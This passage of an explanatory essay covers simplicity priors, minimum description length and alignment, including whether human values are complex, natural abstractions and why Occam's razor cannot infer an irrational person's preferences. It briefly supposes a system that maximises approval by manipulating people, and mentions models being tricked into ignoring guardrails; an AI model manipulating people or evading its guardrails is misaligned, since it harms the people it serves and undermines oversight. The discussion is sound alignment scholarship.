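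The problem is worse when all the examples belong to one class. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes learning English grammar from a dictionary by minimising the total length of the grammar and its exceptions. This method selects the grammar that accepts every string of letters, because it is very short and has no exceptions. Similarly, a record of only approved actions is consistent with the rule that everything is allowed.

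Neural networks can memorise exceptions too. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained a model on artificial data in which a misleading feature matched the label 90% of the time and was easier to learn than the reliable one. The model relied on the misleading feature first. Without details unique to each example, it had to use the reliable feature to get the remaining 10% right. When each example had its own random details, the model used them to memorise the 10% and never switched to the reliable feature. Its training error was zero, so training had no errors left to correct.

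Bayat and colleagues found a similar failure with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. A standard network was right 95.6% of the time on average but only 47.2% of the time on its worst group. They then changed the training to emphasise examples that a model gets wrong when it has not trained on them, so that memorising an exception no longer counted as a success. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 90.5%, while the average fell to 92.4%.

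*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) explains why a network relies on one such feature rather than another by comparing how many examples it would have to memorise with each. This resembles the count of exceptions in the care home. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise proposes that, above a critical amount of data, a general solution is more efficient for a network than memorising.

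The comparison with the simplicity prior is inexact because a network can have spare capacity. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that models in the GPT family can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could store 180 million exceptions of 20 bits each. The simplicity prior halves a rule's weight for every bit in its list of exceptions, regardless of capacity. A training method might penalize those bits much less, and the proxy could then stay favored through far more than 15 exceptions.

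### Minimum description length

Minimum description length, or MDL, is a practical method for making the same trade-off. It chooses the hypothesis for which the following total is smallest:

total length = bits to describe the hypothesis + bits to describe the data with its help

This is Bayes' rule in bits, with the prior as the first term and the likelihood as the second. Unlike Solomonoff induction, MDL selects one hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them. Since nobody can compute the shortest programs, MDL users choose a limited set of hypotheses and a fixed code for describing them. Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* calls the two-part version "crude" and explains that successful applications need more refined codes.

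Vitányi and Li give the example of fitting a curve to points. Suppose 19 of 20 points lie on a parabola, no straight line passes through more than two of the 20, and each number takes ten bits. The parabola needs 30 bits for its three coefficients and 20 for the stray point, a total of 50. A line plus 18 exceptions needs 200 bits, as does a complicated curve through all 20 points, so MDL selects the parabola.

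Vitányi and Li also warn that MDL can select a false, simple hypothesis over a true, complex one. Even when the data fit the complex hypothesis perfectly, MDL may treat them as data from a simpler one with measurement errors. The care-home machine does this for its first 30,000 records.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether neural networks change from one rule to another at the amount of data that MDL predicts. For a rule p and N examples, the expected total length is

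L(p) + N × (H + D(p))

L(p) is the length of the rule's description. H is the uncertainty about each label that no rule can remove, and D(p) is the number of extra bits per label that come from using p instead of the true probabilities. H is the same for every rule, so it doesn't affect the choice. Plotted against N, each rule's cost is a straight line that starts at L(p) and rises by H + D(p) with each example. A short, inaccurate rule starts low and rises steeply, and it meets the line of a longer, more accurate rule at

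N = difference in L ÷ difference in D

In the care home, the difference in L is 300 bits and the difference in D is about 0.01 bits per record. Dividing the first by the second again gives about 30,000 records.

In one experiment, neural networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. The digit's colour matched the correct answer 75% of the time, while its shape always gave the answer. An ideal rule based on colour loses 0.81 bits per image and one based on shape loses none, but colour is much easier to learn. The networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more, so they needed a minimum amount of data to learn the intended rule.

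In a second experiment, Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so that shape could be right at most 85% of the time. The images came from two sources with opposite colour codes, which made colour alone useless. But a strip of pixels at the edge of each image held one of 100 patterns, 50 for each source. A network that memorised which patterns belonged to which source could decode the colour and predict even the flipped labels. As the amount of data grew, the networks' reliance on shape peaked, then fell as they switched to using the patterns.

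MDL may never select the intended rule, however much training data there is. Suppose a proxy takes 100 bits to describe and loses 0.5 bits per example, the target takes 400 and loses 0.2, and a rule that exploits peculiarities of the training data takes 1,000 and loses none. MDL then selects the target between 1,000 and 3,000 examples. But if the third rule takes only 500 bits, MDL switches from the proxy to that rule at 800 examples and never selects the target.

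To predict the switching points, Marty and colleagues had to measure L(p) for a rule inside a network. They used prequential coding, which *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains with a sender and a receiver. Both have the inputs, the same untrained network and the same training procedure. The sender encodes each batch of labels using the predictions of a network trained on the earlier batches, and the receiver repeats the training to decode them. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and can produce the final network. The regret is the number of bits used beyond what the final network would have needed to encode the same labels, and it serves as the length of the network's description. A rule is simple in this sense if a network learns it from few examples.

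Strictly speaking, the code describes labels, not networks. Yang and colleagues prove that when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained parameters. On two standard image datasets, they also found correlations of 0.9 or more between the regret and the difference in performance between training images and new ones.

For each feature, Marty and colleagues trained networks on images with the other features scrambled, and added up the excess loss. They located the observed switching point by shuffling one feature at a time in the test images and measuring how far accuracy fell. Across all settings, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. As the theory predicts, networks switched from a feature to its competitor earlier when the feature was less predictive, and switched to the patterns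 later when there were more of them.

This is good evidence that the trade-off describes these networks, but the experiments cover a narrow range. The networks had two hidden layers, and the tasks were simple because each estimate of description length requires training many networks from scratch. The theory compares rules that each use a separate feature and predicts sudden changes between them, whereas the networks changed gradually and mixed features near the switching point. Marty and colleagues note that real tasks usually have many partly predictive features that interact. Simplicity was measured by how quickly the same kind of network learns each feature, so some of the agreement is to be expected. The result doesn't show that networks are biased toward short programs in Kolmogorov's sense.

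### When simplicity helps

A preference for simplicity helps when the target is the simpler hypothesis. If the target's program is 300 bits shorter than a rival's, the prior odds are 2³⁰⁰ to 1 in its favour, and remain so if no example separates the two. Every target has endless longer rivals that fit the same examples, such as "a good day is one with good care, until next March, and after that one with no complaints". As with the switching rule for 01010101, only the prior counts against such a rule.

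The same training method can therefore help or harm depending on the data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent, a standard method that tends to learn the dominant feature first, with Muon, which learns features more evenly. Both were used to train models to recognise digits in images that also contained a misleading pixel. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the dominant feature and the standard method did better, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

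In the experiment with 100 patterns, shape was the simpler rule, and networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on it because the patterns took too many examples to learn. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data can therefore keep a network relying on the intended rule. To do this, designers would have to know roughly how complex the unwanted rule is and how much better it fits. They would also need enough data to stop the network from relying on any simpler proxy, such as colour in the first experiment.

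## How complex are human values to a learner that already knows the world?

The care-home example used an invented complexity gap of 300 bits. Nobody knows the gap for human values in general, and it depends heavily on what the learner already knows. A program that must define suffering or consent from scratch is very long, but if the learner already has these concepts because it needed them to predict what people do, the program only has to refer to them.

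### The case that values have no short description

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. His 2011 conference paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* states the conclusion in its title, and his *Complexity of value* sets out the argument in parts.

Yudkowsky starts from a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many people value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. He doubts that anyone could encode the list in a page of Python, because the items don't seem to reduce to one another. Freedom, for example, doesn't seem to reduce to happiness, even though more freedom often makes a person happier. A powerful machine built only to maximize happiness would have better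 means than freedom, such as a huge number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all.

Individual items on the list are complicated too. Yudkowsky imagines explaining "worthwhile happiness" to a machine, which first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After more explanation, it proposes a human brain with a wire in the pleasure centre, and then a person in a convincing simulation. When told that relationships should be real, it asks what a good relationship is. Each explanation adds something that the earlier ones did not imply.

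Factual reasoning seems different. Evolution selected people for finding fruit and avoiding snakes, yet their descendants worked out general relativity. Yudkowsky attributes this to a simple core in learning about the world, roughly a preference for simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. If values have no such core, a machine that judges many moral problems well may still fail on a new kind of problem.

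Yudkowsky argues against proposals to reduce all value to one principle, such as Bentham's pleasure, by pointing out that very few strings can be compressed much. This is weak evidence about values, because it concerns strings picked at random, and evolution and history did not produce values that way.

Human values may have a short program in the strict sense. Yudkowsky mentions a simple Turing machine that re-runs evolutionary histories until it finds a species like ours. He sets it aside because it would need an absurd amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species on the way. So the thesis is about descriptions that designers could use, and K could be much smaller than the length of those descriptions because it ignores running time.

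*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) also argues that human values are fragile, so that a mind missing just one of them could create a future we would find nearly worthless. It describes a mind that has every human value except a dislike of repetition and replays a single perfect experience until the end of time. Another mind wants the feeling of discovery or friendship but not the real thing. A third makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them. The LessWrong wiki's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialing a phone number, where getting nine out of ten digits right doesn't reach someone 90% similar to your friend.

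### What the genome can hold

The genome limits how complex the innate part of human values can be. It has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four kinds and so worth two bits, which makes about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Most of the genome has no known function or concerns the body in general, so the share that shapes values must be far smaller. But the 6.2-billion-bit limit is about 20 million times the 300-bit gap in the care home, so it is too high to narrow down the complexity of innate values much.

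The limit also leaves out the machinery that a genome needs to produce a person. A program that computed people's values from the genome would have to describe the cell that reads it and the womb in which the embryo grows.

The genome leaves out everything people acquire after conception, including language, law, religion and the accidents of childhood. It may contain a learning rule that turns an upbringing into values, much as a short program can turn a long input into a long output. An upper limit for an adult's values therefore has to include the experience that shaped them:

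K(adult values) ≤ bits in the genome + bits in the relevant experience + bits for the machinery

How much experience contributes to human values is disputed. In the dialogue *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the writer Scott Alexander imagines a small child whose parents punish it for stealing a cookie. The child could learn either "never steal" or "don't steal if you'll get caught". Five-year-olds get caught even when they expect not to, so the child settles on "never steal" and may never revise it. Yudkowsky briefly replies that the Soviets tried to make new people on the theory that humans have no innate instincts, and failed. That is a reason to think instincts contribute something, but it is compatible with Alexander's story, in which an adult is honest partly because they were caught stealing as a child.

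A machine doesn't have to rebuild all this from the genome. People have written a great deal about their upbringing, laws and quarrels, and a learner that predicts this writing well has already absorbed much of the relevant experience.

### Pointing to a concept instead of building it

Let V be the values and W a learner's model of the world. The conditional complexity K(V|W) counts only the bits needed to state the values once the model is given. It is related to K(V) by

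K(V) ≤ K(W) + K(V|W) + a constant

K(V) may be enormous while K(V|W) is small, because nearly all the bits may lie in W.

Suppose a program that defines consent from scratch takes 50,000 bits, because it must first define people, speech, understanding and threats. Suppose a proxy for consent, "the person signed the form", takes 10,000 bits. A learner that predicts human affairs may already have both among about a million stored concepts, any of which it can pick out with a 20-bit address. If it has no single concept for consent, it might build one from six others.

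| | From scratch | Both concepts in the library | Consent assembled from six concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 50,000 bits | 20 bits | 120 bits |
| Signed the form | 10,000 bits | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| Complexity gap | 40,000 bits | 0 bits | 100 bits |

If each separating case provides ten bits, as in the care home, closing the 40,000-bit gap would take 4,000 cases and closing the 100-bit gap would take ten.

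A reply posted under Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* points out that a better world model makes every goal easier to state, including the unwanted ones, so the proxy gets shorter too. For a learner with a simplicity prior, the difference between K(intended target | W) and K(proxy | W) matters, so a fall in the first is no improvement if the second falls just as much.

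An address can be short only if the model represents the concept separately. A simulation of every atom in a hospital would predict who signs which form, but it would have no variable for consent, and a program that identified consent from the atoms would be long. The pointer argument therefore depends on learners forming concepts roughly like ours.

### Do different minds form the same concepts?

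The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks they often do. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) contrasts the atom-by-atom simulation with neural networks, which also learn to predict but often have a single neuron, or a single direction in the activity of a few neurons, that responds to trees. This happens across a variety of network designs and data sets. Wentworth explains this by proposing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a thing that matters far away from it. Whether something is a tree matters across the street, where most details of its cells make no difference.

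Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give exact conditions under which one learner's concept must also be present in another's model. In their setup, two learners agree on the probabilities of two observations but explain them with different concepts, represented as hidden variables. Once the value of either learner's variable is known, one observation gives no further information about the other. Such a variable is a natural latent if it can also be worked out from either observation alone. For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium can be worked out from either of two distant portions of the gas, and once it is known, the molecules in one portion give no further information about those in the other.

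This follows because anything that both portions reveal must be contained in whatever variable the second learner uses to connect them, so that variable determines the temperature. No weaker condition would give the same guarantee, because the second learner could use one of the observations itself as its hidden variable. A concept that every such learner can recover must therefore be recoverable from each observation alone. The results also hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

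Wentworth and Lorell see evidence of convergence in how babies learn words. A baby can learn a word from a handful of examples, which are too few to single out one meaning from all possible meanings, so the baby must already have a short list of candidates. They also cite engineers' success in merging parts of different neural networks.

The theorem supports the pointer argument less than it may seem to. It shows that the second learner's variables determine the concept, but not that a short program can extract it. An encrypted letter also determines the original, but the program that recovers the original must contain the key. It is also unclear whether values meet the theorem's conditions. Unlike temperature, which is the same throughout the gas, ideas of a good life may differ between two villages. Wentworth is fairly confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions,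 but much less sure that values themselves are, mainly because cultures differ.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find the concept of an electron inside an AI, but that he expects less overlap for concepts about actions and the least for concepts whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, a machine might lack the concept "easy to understand" if nothing in its own workings resembles effort. He puts human values in the same group. This seems too strong for a machine that uses much of its capacity to predict people, since what people find easy affects what they do, whether or not the machine finds anything easy itself.

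### What language models changed

Barnett's argument is about a task MIRI called value identification. He takes this to mean producing an explicit function that separates good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. A machine could understand human values without providing such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 gave sensible verdicts to anyone who asked, and Barnett took this as progress on the task itself. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about the verdicts.

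Barnett also argued that MIRI had expected the task to be hard. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI called the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and gets a flood a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI. The complexity of value was a main reason for expecting this difficulty, so Barnett concluded that MIRI should now think alignment is easier than it had thought before. When he reviewed *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* a year later, he regretted some careless wording but kept the conclusion. He wrote that language models usually do what the user meant, whereas the machines in older thought experiments followed flawed instructions to the letter.

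Commenters restated the argument in terms of description length, saying that a few lines of code that ask GPT what is good are now a very short pointer to roughly human values. One critic answered that code to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up is just as short. Defenders replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model can be part of the system asking the question and share its knowledge. The critic is right that a short pointer proves little by itself. Its usefulness depends on how good the answers are, and on whether they stay good when a powerful system acts on them.

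Comprehension is no longer language models' weak point. The economists Mokski and Shleifer treat them as able to understand diaries, court opinions and news reports well enough to turn them into data. But a model can understand a text and still judge it by someone else's standards. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* describes how a 2021 version of GPT-3, with minimal alignment training, summarised laws, speeches and philosophy from several cultures and recast Australia's firearm policy as a threat to liberty. Current models are far more capable, but capability doesn't determine whose values "good" should refer to.

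### Predicting values and pursuing them

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human verdicts. He thinks the hard part is getting something into a machine's preferences, and that having it in the machine's predictions is necessary but far from sufficient. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. On this view, complexity matters because it makes instilling preferences even harder, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

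Another reply in the discussion of Barnett's essay explains why a learner might model the world accurately without acquiring good values. Reality "bites back" against false beliefs, since a flaw in reasoning that spoils predictions in economics will probably spoil them in biochemistry too, but bad values don't make anyone worse at astrophysics. Ordinary data about the world supply the bits for W but not those for the pointer, which must come from examples of what to aim for or from the design of the system.

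Barnett's supporters answered that designers control the training signal and can penalise bad conduct as consistently as bad predictions. One of them added that the reward model, which scores a system's answers in training from human feedback, starts as a copy of a pretrained language model. It therefore begins with everything that model has learned about people, and, as in the pointer argument, the human ratings only have to select from this knowledge.

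Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, accepted that current language models do care about our preferences, but saw it as an open question whether powerful systems will do so robustly, without also caring about other things and without breaking down when they pursue goals much more intensely. Models that nobody could trick into ignoring their guardrails, even without extra filters, would have changed Kovarik's mind. This question is more useful than whether a model "really" cares, because tests can provide evidence about it.

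### Choosing among nearby concepts

A learner that knows people well has many concepts close to the intended one, such as what people approve of, what they say they want, what they would want on reflection, and what the person labelling the examples would say. An efficient code gives shorter addresses to concepts the learner uses more often, so a concept used once in a thousand steps takes about 10 bits to specify, and one used once in a million takes about 20.

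Approval comes up constantly in human affairs. "What people would want on reflection" requires further choices about whose reflection counts, how long they reflect, what information they have, and what happens if they still disagree. If approval takes 10 bits to specify and reflection takes 110, the prior favours approval by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. More knowledge of the world may not shrink this gap much, because the extra bits record decisions about what to aim for, which the learner doesn't need to make to predict events.

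Barnett thinks ordinary human judgement is a good enough standard. He considers requiring more unreasonable and inconsistent with Yudkowsky's earlier essay on wishes, which described the target as the judgements a person would make. For a task like driving someone to hospital, what people approve of hardly differs from what they would approve of on reflection. The two differ when a system can change what people approve of, or faces a question nobody has thought about.

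One sceptic in the discussion argued that designers should want to load concepts other than human values, such as having a low impact or accepting correction, and that these concepts are missing from the training data because they play no part in everyday life. Someone replied that people do write about them, and that accepting correction is an elaboration of "keep doing what these people say". If so, some safe targets may take less information to point to than human values do.

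### Small errors under strong optimisation

Yudkowsky suggests that a machine with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of value might achieve none of the value, rather than 95% of it. Whether he is right depends on how the parts of value combine and how hard the machine optimises.

Suppose a planner divides 100 units of effort between people's comfort and their freedom, and the true value of a plan is the square root of the product of the two. The best plan gives 50 to each and is worth 50, while a random plan is worth 39 on average. The planner's specification, however, counts only comfort. If the planner generates ten random plans and picks the one with the most comfort, that plan is worth 25 on average. With 1,000 random plans, the average falls to about 3. A planner that maximizes comfort perfectly gives it all 100 units, and the plan is worth 0. If the true value were the sum of comfort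 and freedom, every plan would be worth 100 and leaving freedom out of the specification would do no harm.

So fragility doesn't follow from complexity alone. A learner whose pointer misses the intended concept will probably pick out a similar concept that is complete in itself, so deleting bytes from a handwritten definition is a poor model of the error. The damage then depends on what the world looks like when a powerful system maximises that concept. If the concept is approval, the system might do best by manipulating people.

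### Measuring the conditional gap

Neither side of the Barnett debate gives a figure for the gap, but it could be estimated with prequential coding, which Marty and colleagues used to measure the complexity of rules inside networks. The experimenter would start with a pretrained model and two rules that people can tell apart, such as informed consent and a signed form. Careful judges with full information would label a set of cases by whether consent was informed, including many cases where the two rules give different answers. The experimenter would measure how many bits the model needs to learn these labels, then repeat the measurement with labels based on whether a form was signed. Subtracting the second number from the first would give an estimate of the gap.

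The trend across models would matter more than any single figure. Better knowledge is helping in the way the optimists hope if the gap between the two numbers shrinks towards zero as models improve, but not if both numbers fall and the gap stays the same.

This procedure measures only the model's judgments. A second version should teach the same model to choose plans and count how many examples it needs before its plans respect consent, even when it searches through thousands of alternatives. If this takes about as many bits as learning to judge, then going from representing values to acting on them takes little extra information, at least for models that can be tested this way. If it takes far more, Yudkowsky is right that the difficulty lies in getting a model to act on values it can already represent.

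Training may use many more bits than the shortest program would, so both numbers are only upper estimates, and their difference could be too large or too small. Consent is also a convenient case because careful judges mostly agree about it. There are no trusted labels for what people would want on reflection, so an experimenter would have to use a substitute, such as people's verdicts after a week of discussion.

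## Can a simplicity prior recover what people want from what they do?

Behaviour alone doesn't show what a person wants, because the same actions fit many combinations of aims and mistakes. Preferring short explanations probably doesn't pick out the right combination either, because some of the shortest explanations give the person no aims at all, or treat everything the person does as an aim.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer aims from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine starts with a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and learns behaviour that earns a high total score. The inverse problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised in 2000, is to infer the reward function from the behaviour. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted to model how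 people and animals learn and to give machines rewards to act on. They also thought a reward function often describes behaviour more concisely than a full list of actions, which makes a simplicity prior look like a natural tool.

Suppose Ruth eats a slice of cake every evening and then says she wishes she hadn't. A machine built to help her could keep buying cake or stop, and the right choice depends on what she wants.

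### Aims and mistakes

A learner can infer a reward only by assuming something about how wants lead to actions. If people always act optimally, Ruth wants the cake. A more forgiving assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which a person chooses an action with probability proportional to

exp(β × value of the action)

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. If Ruth eats the cake on 29 evenings out of 30, the odds of eating are 29 to 1, and the learner infers that eating is better for her than abstaining by (ln 29)/β, or about 3.4/β. More evenings like these make the learner more confident. Boltzmann rationality allows for slips, but a person who fits it picks the worse of two options less than half the time. Ruth eats the cake almost every evening, so the model can't count this as a mistake, even if it is one.

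Many human errors are systematic in this way, so the learner has to infer both the reward and how the person acts on it. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second of these a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

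Researchers already knew that different rewards can lead to the same behaviour even with a fixed planner. Doubling every reward, for example, changes no choice. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. A learner could remove the rest by watching a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments, but adding environments doesn't necessarily help if the agent is irrational.

### Any reward fits some planner

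Mindermann and Armstrong make the problem as easy as possible by assuming that the learner already knows Ruth's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. In the care-home example, rare cases could distinguish the intended target from the proxy, but no case can distinguish two compatible pairs here, because both predict the same behaviour in every situation. Evidence about Ruth's behaviour therefore cannot change the prior odds between them.

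Mindermann and Armstrong's first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. Ruth's evenings are thus compatible with her loving cake, hating it, or caring only about something unrelated to it. Mindermann and Armstrong connect this result with Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

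A cautious machine might look for a course of action that is acceptable under every possible reward. A second result shows that there may be none. Define the shortfall of a policy as the difference between the highest total reward available and the total that the policy earns. (The literature calls this "regret", a word kept here for Ruth's feeling.) For any policy π that the machine follows,

largest shortfall of π under any reward ≥ ½ × largest shortfall of any policy under any reward

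The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. Suppose that under the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst policies, the best earns 10 and the worst earns −6. If the machine's policy earns v, its shortfall is 10 − v. Under the negative of this reward function, the best policy earns 6 and the machine's earns −v, so its shortfall is 6 + v. The two shortfalls add up to 16, which is the largest possible shortfall, so at least one of them is 8 or more, half the maximum.

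Everitt and colleagues had proved this for machines whose reward signal may be wrong in any way, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). The result did not surprise them, since the signal has no connection with the true reward if any error is possible. Behaviour likewise has no connection with the true reward if any planner is possible. The usual remedy is to assign some planners and rewards higher probability than others, and a simplicity prior does this without assuming anything specific about people.

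### Three degenerate pairs

Mindermann and Armstrong show that the remedy fails by constructing three pairs from the policy itself. They call these pairs degenerate:

- The indifferent planner returns π whatever the reward is, and the reward is 0 everywhere.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

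The table applies them to Ruth, along with a pair that most people would find reasonable and the opposite of that pair.

| Pair | How Ruth chooses | What she wants | What a machine would do to maximise her reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | By fixed habit | Nothing | Anything at all |
| Greedy | Perfectly | To eat cake, to voice regret, and to do everything else she does | Keep her life exactly as it is |
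| Anti-greedy | As badly as possible | To do none of the things she does | Stop the cake, and also her job and her phone calls to her sister |
| Reasonable | Sensibly, except when cake is in front of her | Some pleasure from cake, but good health more | Help her keep cake out of the house |
| Opposite of reasonable | As the reasonable planner would if every reward changed sign | Bad health and no pleasure | Make her ill and miserable |

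All five pairs predict that Ruth will eat the cake tonight and say that she regrets it.

### Why a simplicity prior doesn't remove them

Take the shortest program for any compatible pair (p, R). Running p on R gives the policy π. A few more instructions turn π into the indifferent planner and attach a reward of 0. This produces a degenerate pair, so

K(indifferent planner, 0) ≤ K(shortest compatible pair) + c

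where c is the length of the added instructions. The same argument covers the other two pairs. The greedy planner needs only a search for the highest score, and its reward function needs only to check whether an action matches π. If the shortest compatible pair takes a million bits and the conversion takes 100, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits.

The proof depends on a language in which these conversions are short. Mindermann and Armstrong call a language c-reasonable if no conversion adds more than c bits, and reasonable if c seems small. A condition like this is necessary because, as with the shortcut machine, one could design a language that writes the correct pair as the single symbol 0.

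A gap of c bits can still matter. If Ruth's reasonable pair were the shortest and the degenerate pairs were 100 bits longer, the prior would favour the reasonable pair over each of them by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. The theorem allows this, so it doesn't by itself show that a simplicity prior picks a degenerate pair. In the published reviews for NIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, one reviewer made a related complaint about the submitted version. The reviewer wrote that the constant might be large, and that the number of pairs within that many bits of the shortest grows exponentially with the constant, so being among the shortest might not mean much.

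Counting running time as well as length doesn't help. The indifferent pair takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself. The greedy pair is slow if implemented naively, because it runs the policy once for every available action. But an appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes a planner that reads the reward function's source code, detects the policy inside it, and runs that policy only once.

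Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the reward of 0, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs but permits mixtures of them, such as the indifferent pair on weekdays and the greedy pair at weekends.

### A person's values and their opposite

The last row of the table comes from changing the sign of the reward and then adjusting the planner to cancel the change. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then

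(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so if the reasonable pair is compatible with Ruth's policy, so is its opposite. The conversion takes at most c bits in either direction, because changing both signs twice restores the original pair. The complexities of the two pairs therefore differ by at most c.

If c is 10, one pair may still be 1,024 times as probable as the other. The theorem doesn't settle which pair is shorter. The true pair may look shorter, since the obvious way to write its opposite is to add two minus signs, but a small change of language can reverse the order. A designer who relied on this difference would be risking Ruth's welfare on a few bits that depend on notation, and watching her for longer would give no evidence for one pair over the other.

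### Is the reasonable pair really longer?

Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, but do not prove, that any reasonable pair is considerably more complex than the shortest compatible ones, partly because a reasonable pair has to specify how irrational the person is in every situation. In one experiment, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair must capture such differences, whereas a degenerate pair treats the person as equally rational in every situation.

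They also argue that the policy doesn't determine where rationality ends and preference begins. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. People disagree about which choices are rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. If describing Ruth reasonably takes 30 independent yes-or-no decisions of this kind, those decisions add 30 bits to the policy, and the prior favours a pair that leaves them out by about a billion to one. Finally, people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

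The search is weak evidence, since a short program can be very hard to find. The other arguments show that a reasonable pair contains information that the policy alone doesn't give, but this doesn't imply that the pair is longer than the shortest program for the policy. The shortest way to compute Ruth's behaviour might be to compute what she wants and then how she falls short of it. In that case the reasonable pair would be among the shortest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they are built from it.

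The conjecture nevertheless seems likely to be true. The shortest program for Ruth's behaviour would probably describe a brain and its history, and it needn't have separate parts for her wants and her failings. Somebody would have to add that division, and people disagree about where it belongs.

A critic could object that the argument works equally well against physics. One can describe the universe with an empty starting state and "laws" that simply list every event, yet physicists still rely on Occam's razor. Armstrong gives a partial answer in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, using a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation can distinguish this theory from general relativity, but the choice between them doesn't affect any forecast. Two accounts of what Ruth wants can also agree on every forecast, but the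 choice between them matters because a machine will help her if it acts on one and harm her if it acts on the other.

### Normative assumptions

People constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. In *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong defines one as an assumption that distinguishes between two pairs with the same policy. Such an assumption works like a change to the prior. No observation can confirm it, so Armstrong regards it as part of the definition of what the person wants.

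Asking Ruth what she wants helps only if the learner assumes that her answers are true, at least in some circumstances. Her policy already includes everything she would say in answer to any question, and all five pairs predict the same answers.

Suppose the learner assumes that when Ruth regrets an action, another action would have been better for her. This excludes the indifferent pair, under which no action is better than any other. It also excludes the greedy pair and the opposite of the reasonable pair, because under both of them eating the cake was the right choice. The anti-greedy pair remains possible, because under it eating the cake was a mistake. But Ruth also says she is glad she phoned her sister, and if the learner trusts gladness too, that excludes the anti-greedy pair.

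Simplicity becomes useful again once we make such an assumption. In Armstrong's example, a person is given either a sword or a phone, and is happy with the sword and unhappy with the phone. If we trust these reactions, we can conclude that the person prefers the sword, but not that the person is rational. They might want the sword and also want to lie about it, but lie so badly that they reveal the truth. If they also take steps to get the sword, this explanation requires a planner that is good at getting things but very bad at lying. As the test is repeated with different objects, such a planner looks more and more contrived compared with one that is competent at both.

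Expressions of regret aren't always sincere. Ruth may claim to regret the cake only because she is talking to a friend on a diet. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined a person who regrets every choice, whose regret would reveal nothing. A rule that covers such cases is longer, and with enough exceptions the learner again has to separate complicated biases from complicated values. Armstrong points out in *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* that asking people which statements to trust only produces more statements.

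Armstrong also uses variations on the price experiment to show how people distinguish bias from reasonable behaviour. If a random number changes what buyers offer, nearly everyone calls it a bias. If the seller insults some buyers and compliments others, a difference in offers seems more reasonable, and if the exchange is broadcast to the world, the difference seems perfectly rational. On this view, much of our idea of rationality is a theory of what shouldn't affect our decisions. Armstrong therefore suggests teaching a machine to recognise the emotions and stories that people consider important before it interprets what they say.

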